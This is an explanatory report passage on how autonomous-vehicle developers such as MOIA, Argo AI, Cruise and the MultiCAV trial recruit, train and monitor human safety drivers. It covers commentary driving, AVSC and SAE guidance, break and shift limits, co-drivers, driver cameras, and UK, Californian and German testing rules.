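Companies recruit different kinds of drivers. MOIA takes some of its safety drivers from its own ridepooling service. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, has used racing instructors. Its head test driver, Gilad Galili, says a good test driver perceives all the drivers around the vehicle and understands their intentions. In a job advert online in 2026, Wayve listed a qualification as a driving instructor or emergency-response driver as desirable. British instructors and emergency drivers often learn commentary, so some of Wayve's recruits may already know the technique.

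ADMT, a Volkswagen company that develops autonomous transport services, gives its trainers a say in hiring. The duties listed in its 2026 advert for a trainer in the United States include designing interview routes that test knowledge of local traffic law, assessing applicants' driving and recommending whom to hire.

### MOIA's course, from commentary to Hamburg

Successful applicants begin with a course called Fit-for-Safety-Driver, where they learn traffic regulations and vehicle procedures, some of them long. Nicholas says that an autonomous car differs most from an ordinary one in how it starts, with the driving software, cameras and lidar (laser sensors) coming on in stages before the journey.

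Trainees start commentary early in the course. According to Nicholas, they comment on everything they see during a drive, from no-parking signs to pedestrians, with a trainer present. The trainers' article lists commentary among the theoretical foundations, which sounds more like a classroom exercise. MOIA may teach it both ways, or may have changed the course between the two accounts.

Trainees also have to unlearn some habits. MOIA's ridepooling drivers learn to drive calmly and smoothly, but in one session on a test track, trainers test their reactions by having them drive fast, weave forwards and backwards through slaloms, and practise braking. Nicholas calls the session a lot of fun, but the trainers grade it strictly, and trainees may drive an autonomous vehicle only afterwards.

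Trainees get to know the vehicle on a track laid out like a small city, which the trainers say is in Munich. "Interaction drivers" play the other road users, so trainees can practise everyday situations without waiting for them to occur. If a trainee reacts late when a car pulls out, for instance, the trainer can ask the interaction drivers to repeat the scene.

Nicholas first drove the autonomous shuttle on the test track as part of his commentary training. He had to comment on everything he could see in all directions, and another safety driver came along on the first journeys. In the last stage, trainees drive in public traffic in Hamburg, on streets where MOIA's autonomous vehicles already operate. They work in small groups under close supervision throughout the course.

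MOIA does not give the length of the course in the interview, the trainers' article or its help page, though the trainers call it intensive.

### Commentary as a check on the sensors

The trainers say commentary sharpens awareness, but Nicholas says drivers use it to check whether the cameras and lidar detect everything the driver sees. If the sensors miss something, the driver has to document the error.

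This would explain why trainees mention no-parking signs, which British instructors would usually leave out unless the driver was about to stop. Drivers have to be selective when the aim is to anticipate danger, but they should mention as much as possible when checking sensors, because the software could miss any of it. Nobody can do both on a busy street, so a trainer should tell trainees which purpose an exercise serves.

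Nicholas does not describe how anyone compares the commentary with the sensor data. A second person could listen while watching a screen showing what the system has detected, or engineers could play back a recording later. Comparing them live would also teach the trainee what the car tends to miss, because the trainee would find out about each miss while the street was still in view.

He describes continuous commentary only during training. His explanation raises the possibility that MOIA's drivers also give live commentary during road tests, since finding sensor errors is part of their daily work. For working drivers, though, MOIA's help page mentions voice notes, which record particular observations.

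### Teaching someone to comment

A full course in commentary would start with the trainee listening to an expert and end with the trainee giving commentary while supervising the car. The table combines steps from several sources, and no company publishes the whole sequence.

| Step | What the trainee does | Where the step is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Listens while an instructor comments on the road | Experiments with ordinary drivers |
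| Video | Comments on filmed traffic | Experiments with ordinary drivers |
| Passenger seat | Comments while someone else drives | No source for commentary. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests ride-alongs for learning the safety driver's job |
| Manual driving | Comments while driving, with a trainer present | General driver instruction. MOIA describes commentary on a drive with a trainer, but not the type of vehicle |
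| Test vehicle on a track | Comments in an autonomous vehicle, with another safety driver aboard | MOIA, which does not say whether the automation was on |
| Feedback | Goes through omissions and late predictions with the trainer | General driver instruction. ADMT documents real-time feedback, but not on commentary |

Each step is slightly harder than the one before. A trainee watching a video only has to look and speak, and the trainer can pause it to point out a missed cyclist. In the passenger seat, the trainee has to keep up with live traffic but still doesn't have to steer. In manual driving, the trainee also has to operate the controls. In an autonomous vehicle, the trainee gives up the controls again but has to judge what the software is about to do.

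That last step needs the most protection. Speaking slowed some people's responses in experiments, so a closed track and a second safety driver, as in Nicholas's first journeys, are sensible until the trainer knows whether speaking slows this trainee.

Feedback works best when the trainer separates what the trainee failed to see from what the trainee chose not to say. Suppose a two-minute drive includes ten things that could have changed the car's speed or position, and the trainee mentions seven. The trainer can stop the car and ask about the other three. If the trainee remembers a side road but thought it unimportant, the two of them need to discuss priorities, but if the trainee doesn't remember it, the trainee needs to practise looking.

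Late predictions are harder to notice because the words may be correct. "The bus is pulling out" is accurate, but the bus has already started to move. If the trainee had said "doors closing, it may go" three seconds earlier, they could have eased off instead of braking. The trainer can note whether each prediction came before the event, and a recording with video would settle disagreements.

During supervision, the trainer should also listen for what the trainee expects the car to do, and might ask, "Where should the car have slowed down by now?" Such questions adapt general driving instruction to the safety driver's job. MOIA has not published the feedback its trainers give.

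### Why talking feels strange at first

Saskia, the MOIA trainer who says commentary feels unusual at first, explains that people often drive on instinct and do not always have the full picture. An experienced driver may steer away from a parked car without thinking that a door might open. To comment on the movement, the driver has to notice the reason for it, and may discover that it was only habit.

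Commentary driving may be harder for experienced drivers than for beginners. MOIA's former ridepooling drivers have spent years in Hamburg traffic and now do much of their driving without putting it into words. Like the driver in the roundabout recordings, they may need several practice trips.

Safety drivers also need time to get used to letting the vehicle drive. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, and their trainer. The trainer called it "a bit of a weird experience" at first. One driver found it scary when the bus accelerated quickly to 20 mph after he switched on the automation.

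MOIA's order has the advantage of separating these two adjustments. Trainees begin practising commentary before they get to know the autonomous vehicle, so they don't have to learn it at the same time as they learn to trust their judgement of the software.

### The consortium's five stages

In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a voluntary framework for training safety drivers. Its five stages are selection, basic driver training, training on the automated driving system, first drives on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation. MOIA's stages follow nearly the same order.

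Basic training begins in a classroom and moves to manual driving on a closed course. Trainees learn about stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres and defensive driving, as well as how to stay alert and recognise when their attention is slipping. They then practise with other road users in conditions like those of the planned tests, including supervised manual driving on public roads. Before moving on to the automated system, they must pass a written exam and show an experienced instructor that they can drive well, a requirement the consortium calls a stage gate.

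The third stage starts with lessons on the sensors, the controls and the software's limits, so that trainees know when to trust the system. On the closed course, they learn the system's normal behaviour and practise with deliberately caused faults. They then take a second written test and another assessment on the course. People who fail should not go on to public-road tests.

Passing an exam on the track doesn't qualify a trainee to work without supervision. On public roads, trainees may begin by riding along or working as the co-driver, listening to how an experienced crew talks. They then supervise the car themselves while experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic.

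The framework sets no pass marks or minimum hours. That is reasonable for guidance meant to fit both a slow campus shuttle and a car on a city motorway, but it allows two companies to follow the same stages with very different standards. One could require a trainee to handle 20 faults without a mistake, and another could accept a single successful stop.

The consortium also recommends frequent attention exercises at random moments. These test how trainees respond and should help them notice when they need to refocus. The consortium does not name commentary or any other technique, but commentary would suit these exercises because a trainee who suddenly has nothing to say may realise that they have stopped looking.

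### How the company courses compare

Argo AI paid the closest attention to the consortium's guidance. In 2021 it asked TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit how it selected, trained and supervised its test specialists, although no American law required this. The auditors checked these practices against the guidance and SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). Argo AI announced that it met both and sometimes exceeded them.

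The audit is good evidence that Argo's procedures matched the industry's own recommendations, but much weaker evidence that the training worked. The announcement gives no figures for missed hazards or late takeovers, and drivers can become inattentive even when their company follows every procedure.

Argo's four-week course prepared people for both front seats. In the right-hand seat, trainees learned to follow what the software detected and predicted, and to tell the driver when to take over. The job advert compares this work to a virtual driving task. Time in that seat could help a future driver anticipate failures.

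Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, also trained its drivers for a month. Hawkins, in *How GM trains human drivers to monitor its autonomous cars*, reported in June 2018 that the month covered everything from classroom lessons to public roads. But GM Authority wrote that trainees spent a month in the classroom before moving to a stationary car. Hawkins is probably right, because his article included Cruise's own document, while GM Authority relied on another outlet's report. TechRadar's *How GM Cruise trains the humans who operate its self-driving cars* also says the training lasted a month.

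Cruise had earlier described its course to California's regulators as "multi day", and it lengthened the course to a month in June 2017. Uber, whose training had not prevented the Tempe crash, reported that its course lasted about three weeks.

Cruise let the person at the wheel dictate observations to the co-driver, who recorded them. This is one of the few documented examples of a safety driver talking during tests, but the observations were feedback about the vehicle, and Hawkins does not describe a continuous commentary.

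Optimus Ride's *Safe Testing of Automated Driving Systems* describes training for slow electric shuttles on campuses and similar sites. The company no longer operates in Massachusetts, and the state keeps the document as a historical record. It refers to four phases but lists five, perhaps because the last one begins after certification. Trainees started with vehicle logs, a test track and supervised road driving. They then learned how the system normally behaves, followed by its warnings and faults. They needed a manager's approval before driving with colleagues on public roads.

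Start-ups could also buy training from a specialist. Billington (2018) reported in *Independent driving course for autonomous vehicles launches* that CAT Driver Training, a British company that trains engineers to drive, had started a course. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the course gained official accreditation in March 2019. It lasted four days and combined public roads with five circuits at Millbrook Proving Ground. The company's founder intended it for technology companies with little experience of test tracks.

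A developer that buys a training course is still responsible for its drivers' competence. CAT Driver Training's *Autonomous Safety Driver & Operator* quotes the British government's code, which gives that responsibility to the organisation running the trial. A four-day course could teach someone to handle a car near its limits, but the developer would still have to teach them how its own software fails.

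Current American programmes publish less about how long training lasts. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes classroom or online lessons, mentoring in the vehicle and continuing education. Each site adds lessons on local traffic laws and roads. Motional separately evaluates manual driving, including hazard recognition. At ADMT, trainers teach manual driving, switching the automation on and off, and responses to deliberately caused faults.

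| Programme | Length | Stages | Assessment | Commentary documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017–18 | About three weeks | Included track exercises with dummy pedestrians | Not given | No |
| Cruise, 2018 | One month | Classroom, car, private roads, public roads | Exams and in-car audits | No |
| CAT Driver Training, 2019 | Four days | Public roads and proving ground | Driving and written tests | No |
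| Argo AI, 2021 | Four weeks | Classroom, test track, public roads | On-road evaluations | No |
| Optimus Ride, historical | Not given | Four announced, five listed | Evaluation before certification, then audits | No |
| MultiCAV minibus, 2023 | Under two days | Off-road track, classroom, bus route | No formal test, at least two supervised loops | No |
| MOIA, 2025 | Not given | Commentary and theory, test track, Hamburg traffic | Simulator, driving test, graded safety session | Yes |
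| Motional, 2026 | Not given | Lessons, in-vehicle mentoring, continuing education | Knowledge and skills tests | No |
| ADMT (United States), 2026 | Not given | Classroom and in-vehicle training | Tests and standard marking criteria | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the company's course descriptions do not mention commentary. Its trainers may still use commentary, since job adverts and press releases leave out most of what happens in a lesson. ADMT and MOIA both belong to Volkswagen, but ADMT's American trainers may not teach the same method as MOIA's.

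Course lengths are also hard to compare because they depend on who is being trained. An office worker who can type has more to learn in a month than a racing instructor does. Transport Topics' *Driver Training, Monitoring Could Help Ensure Safe Testing, Deployment of Automated Trucks* describes a much longer college programme for people with three years' driving experience. Students could finish its 12 credits in one semester, but most needed two because they had to keep working. Their months of part-time study may have included fewer hours at the wheel than Argo's four-week course.

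### The MultiCAV drivers' two days

The MultiCAV course was by far the shortest. Flower and colleagues give the fullest account of how such training turned out. The bus company advertised the role on a depot noticeboard and chose six drivers based on their driving experience, collisions, complaints and attitude to the trial. The six had between four and 16 years' experience.

The trainers began on an old airfield runway, where the six drivers together had two or three hours. A morning in the classroom followed. The trainers had considered starting in the classroom, but decided the lessons would mean more to people who had already felt the bus drive itself. One driver said the classroom had reinforced what he had learned on the runway.

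The third session lasted four hours for the whole group and took place on the route, a 20 mph circuit of a business park that took about 12 minutes to drive. If the drivers had equal turns in both practical sessions, each spent only about 60 to 70 minutes in the driving seat. There was no formal test. Driving at least two loops of the route counted as proof that a driver had understood the bus, and anyone who worried the trainers would have had to stop.

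The drivers praised the training and suggested no changes. They also completed 12 weeks of passenger service, first on the business park and later on a busier route to a railway station, without a collision or near miss. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because accidents are rare and the record covers only 12 weeks of one small bus, usually with two drivers aboard. The researchers relied on interviews and did not measure takeover times or where the drivers looked.

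After the two-day course, the drivers still had different ideas of what the automation could do. Flower and colleagues recommend that future trainers explain this more clearly, and cover how close to the kerb the bus drives. The drivers learned much of what they knew over the following weeks, from engineers who were often aboard and answered their questions.

The trainer told the drivers to take control whenever they were in doubt, but on the first loops he also encouraged them to relax and intervene less often. This advice made sense for getting a nervous driver used to the bus, though repeating it too often could teach a driver to wait before taking control. Argo's managers instead encouraged drivers to intervene more often.

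Experience can change what a driver learned in training. One driver's bus normally passed close to the kerb and corrected itself, so he no longer intervened every time. When it mounted the kerb at a roundabout on one trip, he did not take over immediately because he expected it to correct itself, though on his first day he would probably have grabbed the wheel.

### Refresher training and what a pass can show

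A good result on the final exam shows that a driver can supervise the car well, but not that the driver will do so on every shift. The exam is short and busy, and the driver knows the examiner is watching. On a working shift several months later, the driver may have no one watching and may not have needed to intervene for days.

A driver's knowledge of the car goes out of date when the software changes. An update might make the car brake later for buses or cut closer to parked cars, which a driver who learned the old behaviour would not expect. ADMT's trainers test each new release before they add it to their lessons. Motional sends its drivers regular updates on software and vehicle behaviour. MOIA holds regular reviews and refresher courses after the initial training.

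The consortium recommends refresher training for everyone from time to time, and remedial training for drivers whose skills have declined. Remedial training can also follow a rule violation or a long absence from testing, and may mean repeating the whole course. Refreshers should include evasive manoeuvres and deliberately caused faults on the closed course. The consortium also wants written tests on the current hardware and software, and a review of the training programme at least once a year.

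Argo required its test specialists to complete a recertification lasting several days every year. Optimus Ride paired newly certified drivers with experienced staff until the new drivers had enough hours in the vehicle, then checked their performance in scheduled and random audits. The random audits were probably a better measure of ordinary work, because drivers could not prepare for them.

None of these companies describes refresher training in commentary, not even MOIA, though it would be easy to add. Every few months, a trainer could listen to a driver for 20 minutes on a familiar route and compare the driver's omissions and late predictions with those from the original course. The trainer could also listen for stock phrases, which would be a warning sign.

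There is little research on how often to repeat this. The 2002 experiment with young drivers covered only three to six months after training, so an annual check would leave a gap at least twice as long. Even a monthly check would have the same weakness as the final exam, because the driver would know that a trainer was listening.

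## Breaks, monitoring and rules for safety drivers

A driver who has passed every test can still arrive tired, look away or lose concentration during a shift. Companies address this with rest breaks, a second crew member and cameras, none of which depends on the driver speaking. Live commentary would mainly add evidence of what the driver has understood about the road, which breaks and cameras cannot provide.

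### Breaks and shift limits

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated operation. It calls this a baseline, which companies should adjust for the complexity of the operating environment, the maturity of the software and the driver's rest since the last shift. A driver who worked late the night before and is now supervising a car in a crowded city centre should probably take a break well before two hours are up.

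Better software doesn't justify longer stints, because rarer failures make the car harder to supervise. Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* reports SAE International's related view that early prototypes, which need frequent intervention, require different skills from more advanced ones.

Breaks limit fatigue better than they prevent short lapses. In the simulator experiment with 60 drivers, most of the decline came within the first 20 minutes, and the driver in the Tempe crash had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. A break after two hours would have come too late for all of them. The consortium says it based its rest periods on developers' experience and research into human limits, but it cites no comparison of different intervals.

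A driver who takes 15 minutes off after every two hours could still supervise for seven and a quarter hours of an eight-hour shift. The consortium therefore wants each company to set a written maximum for the hours its drivers and co-drivers work in any 24-hour period. The limit should cover manual driving and work outside the car as well as supervision, because a driver who switches to another task, such as driving the car back to the depot, is still not resting.

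The consortium found no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, so it doesn't set the maximum itself and instead points to American limits for other jobs. Pilots may fly for eight or nine hours, depending on when their duty starts. Commercial drivers may drive for ten hours with passengers or 11 with freight, and railway staff who move trains may work for 12. Companies can decide which of these limits is most relevant, so two companies following the same advice could set very different limits.

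At Argo AI, test specialists had to take a break at least every two hours and could take one at any other time. According to Deadline Detroit, they could also swap seats whenever they liked, or ask to spend a day working in the garage or office instead of driving. These options help only if people notice that they are getting tired and feel free to say so. Paid breaks can make it easier to speak up. The consortium notes that US federal rules count breaks of about five to 20 minutes as working time, so a driver shouldn't lose wages for a 15-minute break.

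The consortium's checks before a trip include whether the crew are rested and unaffected by medication. A colleague might eventually hear drowsiness in a driver's commentary, but by then the car would already be in traffic.

### Two people in the car

Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks owned by Daimler Truck, requires a second person, called a Safety Conductor, to ride with the safety driver whenever the automated driving system is engaged. According to Torc (2021), the safety driver may not do any other job while the truck is moving. The Safety Conductor runs the test, makes sure someone takes notes, handles outside communication, monitors the driver's performance, and can pause or stop the test.

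With this arrangement, the Safety Conductor can notice lapses that a lone driver's commentary would not reveal, such as the driver's eyes closing or a hand reaching for a phone. The Safety Conductor can then end the test.

The consortium recommends a two-person crew only for early-stage testing, when developers are demonstrating a prototype in its operating environment. But a company that removes the co-driver once failures become rare loses a check on the safety driver's attention when that check is most useful.

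A second person can also cause problems, because each may assume the other is watching, and a friendly crew may start chatting. The consortium asks for a clear division of duties but says either person must be free to raise any concern. Argo gave its specialists a different partner every day, in case familiarity made them less attentive, and had managers join rides at random. These precautions are sensible, but Argo gave no figures on how many lapses they caught.

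### Cameras and recordings

A camera facing the driver can detect within seconds when the driver looks away from the road. The consortium says that companies testing on public roads should monitor and record their drivers in some way. Depending on the system under test, the equipment should give live warnings about alertness, gaze, head position and whether the hands are near the wheel. If it gives no live warnings, someone should review the data periodically.

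Gaze is only a rough guide to attention. A driver can look straight at a cyclist without expecting her to move out, and a camera that tracks gaze will still record the driver as attentive. A monitor that accepts only a forward gaze would also wrongly flag a mirror check as inattention.

Under the 2023 version of the UK government's trialling code, companies should have a process for monitoring the driver's situation awareness and capturing distraction, especially before control changes hands. Companies can choose the method. Commentary could be part of it, because a driver who says "cyclist will move out" reveals a prediction that a camera recording the driver's gaze could not detect.

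The monitoring equipment also has to be reliable. The consortium wants mature technology that the company has already tested, so that no drive combines an experimental monitor with an experimental automated driving system. If the monitor gave a false alarm every few minutes, the driver would soon learn to ignore it.

Recordings are useful only if supervisors watch enough of them. Suppose a driver works 20 shifts in a month and uses a phone on every one, and a reviewer who watches the recording of any shift will notice. If each shift has a one-in-20 chance of being reviewed, the driver has a 36% chance of going unnoticed all month. If the chance is one in five, that falls to about 1%. The consortium says that reviews should be periodic but doesn't say how frequent.

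Reviewers could also check recordings of a driver's commentary. The UK government suggests that companies consider recording video and audio, and recommends a data recorder that logs speed, braking, steering and the driver's interventions at least ten times a second. By comparing the audio with the logged data, a reviewer could tell whether the driver said "bus may pull out" before or after the car braked. This would take far longer than checking footage for phone use, so it would be practical only for short samples.

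### How continuous speech could get in the way

In the invented commentary on an urban street, the safety driver spoke 77 words in 30 seconds. At that rate, the driver would speak about 18,500 words in a two-hour stint. Drivers on quieter roads would have less to say, but even half as much would be hard on the voice day after day.

The mental effort may be a bigger problem. The consortium describes mental fatigue as losing focus from concentrating or thinking too hard or too long. A driver who predicts and describes the traffic for two hours could therefore need a break sooner than one who watches in silence. The experiments on commentary were too short to test this.

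Speech could also mask an alarm. The UK government wants companies to give the driver an audible warning if the technology under trial fails, with an optional visual warning as well. The consortium bans headphones and says the radio must never drown out the car's sounds, but it doesn't discuss the driver's own voice.

Even a driver who hears an alarm may finish their sentence before responding. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres during two seconds of talking. A vibrating seat or steering wheel would not compete with speech, and the UK government suggests considering signals that the driver can feel. A developer that uses live commentary would need to test its alarms while someone is talking.

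Commentary could also drown out a co-driver's warning. The crew could reserve one short word, such as "stop", for interruptions and practise falling silent when they hear it. The consortium wants crews to talk only about operating the vehicle safely, and commentary would satisfy that rule.

A fluent commentary might also make a colleague too confident in the driver. A co-driver who is busy with the software may not notice that the driver is reciting stock phrases. Specific details are better evidence of attention than fluency is, because a phrase like "man with a pushchair, waiting to cross" depends on who is there that day, while "crossing ahead" would be true on every trip. Gaze data would also help, because a driver who describes the left pavement without ever looking towards it is probably guessing.

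### Speaking for part of the shift

A company could reduce these problems by having drivers comment for short periods, such as two minutes in every 15. Drivers would then speak for 16 minutes of a two-hour stint instead of all 120. If a co-driver or a timer started each period at an unpredictable moment, the driver couldn't save their attention for it. Colleagues couldn't hear a lapse as it happened during the other 104 minutes, so the commentary would serve mainly to refocus the driver, much like the random attention exercises that the consortium recommends in training.

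The driver could also speak only in complex traffic, where there are more hazards to miss. However, that is also where the driver has most to predict and the co-driver is most likely to need to interrupt. In some experiments, speaking slowed some people's responses, which is a reason to do the opposite and comment only on quiet stretches. But a quiet road offers little to comment on, so the driver may soon fall back on stock phrases.

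A driver could also stop speaking as soon as a takeover seemed likely. That would leave more attention for the mirrors and controls and let the co-driver speak. But the driver would have to recognise the moment early enough, and a driver who missed the hazard would carry on talking.

These options are suggestions rather than documented practice. Neither the consortium nor Argo describes a schedule for live commentary, and MOIA doesn't say how long its trainees talk at a time. A developer would have to find its own limits, preferably by testing drivers on a closed track, both when they are fresh and near the end of a shift.

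### What British law and guidance ask for

British law sets only a few conditions for a trial. There must be a driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control, and the vehicle must be roadworthy and insured. Ordinary traffic law also applies while the software is driving, so a safety driver may not look at a screen unless it shows information relevant to the journey.

Most of the detailed rules for safety drivers are guidance rather than law. In its 2023 code, the UK government advises companies to have procedures against fatigue, which could include limits on daily hours and the length of each session. It also advises them to consult the national rules on drivers' hours and consider having a back-up driver. Safety drivers are advised to keep looking where a normal driver would look, so that they don't distract other road users. If a company doesn't follow the code, that may affect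 its liability in court, but following it doesn't guarantee immunity.

The government revised the code on 24 June 2026. The changes simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), so companies should check the 2023 advice against the newer text. The 2023 sections on safety drivers don't mention commentary driving.

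Sources differ on whether the safety driver has to be in the vehicle. The 2023 code allows the driver to be outside it if they can still take control, but the law firm Shoosmiths says in *Automated vehicles government launches self-driving pilot scheme* that trials under the code still require a safety driver inside. The UK government's *Interacting with self-driving vehicles* places pilots with no safety driver outside the code.

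BSI publishes more detailed documents for companies to use alongside the code. One of them, PAS 1884, is a guide to safety operators dating from November 2021. BSI's published summary lists the guide's training topics, which include expected and unexpected vehicle behaviour, the test route, the criteria for abandoning a test and the points at which control is transferred. The guide also covers fitness to drive, skills tests, refresher training and performance records. Commentary driving isn't on the list, but the summary names subjects rather than teaching methods, so the full guide may still cover it.

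BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), also known as PAS 1881, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a trial is acceptably safe. PAS 1881 applies to trials in which someone inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. Companies have to show that the driver can rely on the controls for overriding the automation, both in emergencies and in early takeovers. ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025) lists the design of these controls among the main changes from the previous edition.

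The requirements in PAS 1881 are conditions for claiming compliance with the standard. Fowler (2020) explains in *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* that complying with the first edition cannot give a company immunity from its legal obligations. BSI's summary of the 2026 edition doesn't mention commentary.

### American standards, and the law in California and Germany

SAE International's main guidance on safety drivers, J3018, is a voluntary recommended practice. The December 2020 version was still current in the summer of 2026. SAE rewrote the document to include the consortium's advice, so a company that cites both is largely citing the same recommendations. SAE also recommends that novice testers work with experienced ones, and that managers explain the testing rules and any updates that affect the vehicle's performance.

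J3018 applies only to safety drivers inside the vehicle, and it doesn't cover closed-course testing. SAE sells the full text, and the public summary doesn't mention commentary. The consortium's document is publicly available and doesn't mention it either.

In July 2026 SAE International added a scheme for certifying individual drivers, set out in *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Approved examiners test a driver's skills and award an endorsement at one of several levels, which test facilities and other employers can use when they look for drivers. A company could use the endorsement as a starting point for its own assessment, but it would still need to train the driver on its own software.

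| Document | Latest version | Status | Commentary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK trialling code | June 2026 | Guidance that also sets out legal duties | Omitted from the safety driver sections of the 2023 text |
| PAS 1884 | November 2021 | Voluntary guide | Not in the public summary |
| PAS 1881 | 2026 | Voluntary specification | Not in the public summary |
| SAE J3018 | December 2020 | Voluntary recommended practice | Not in the public summary, full text on sale |
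| SAE J3300/3, the driver certification scheme | July 2026 | Voluntary recommended practice | Not in the public summary |
| Consortium best practice | November 2019 | Voluntary | Omitted |

California's testing regulations, as amended in 2018, require the test driver to either control the car or actively monitor it, ready to take over immediately. The driver must also have completed the developer's training programme. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, applies to MOIA's safety drivers in Hamburg. It requires companies to have a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority to test automated vehicles on public roads, and the driver or an on-site technical supervisor must monitor the vehicle throughout the test. Either set of rules may have changed since then, so a company testing in late 2026 would need to check the current text.
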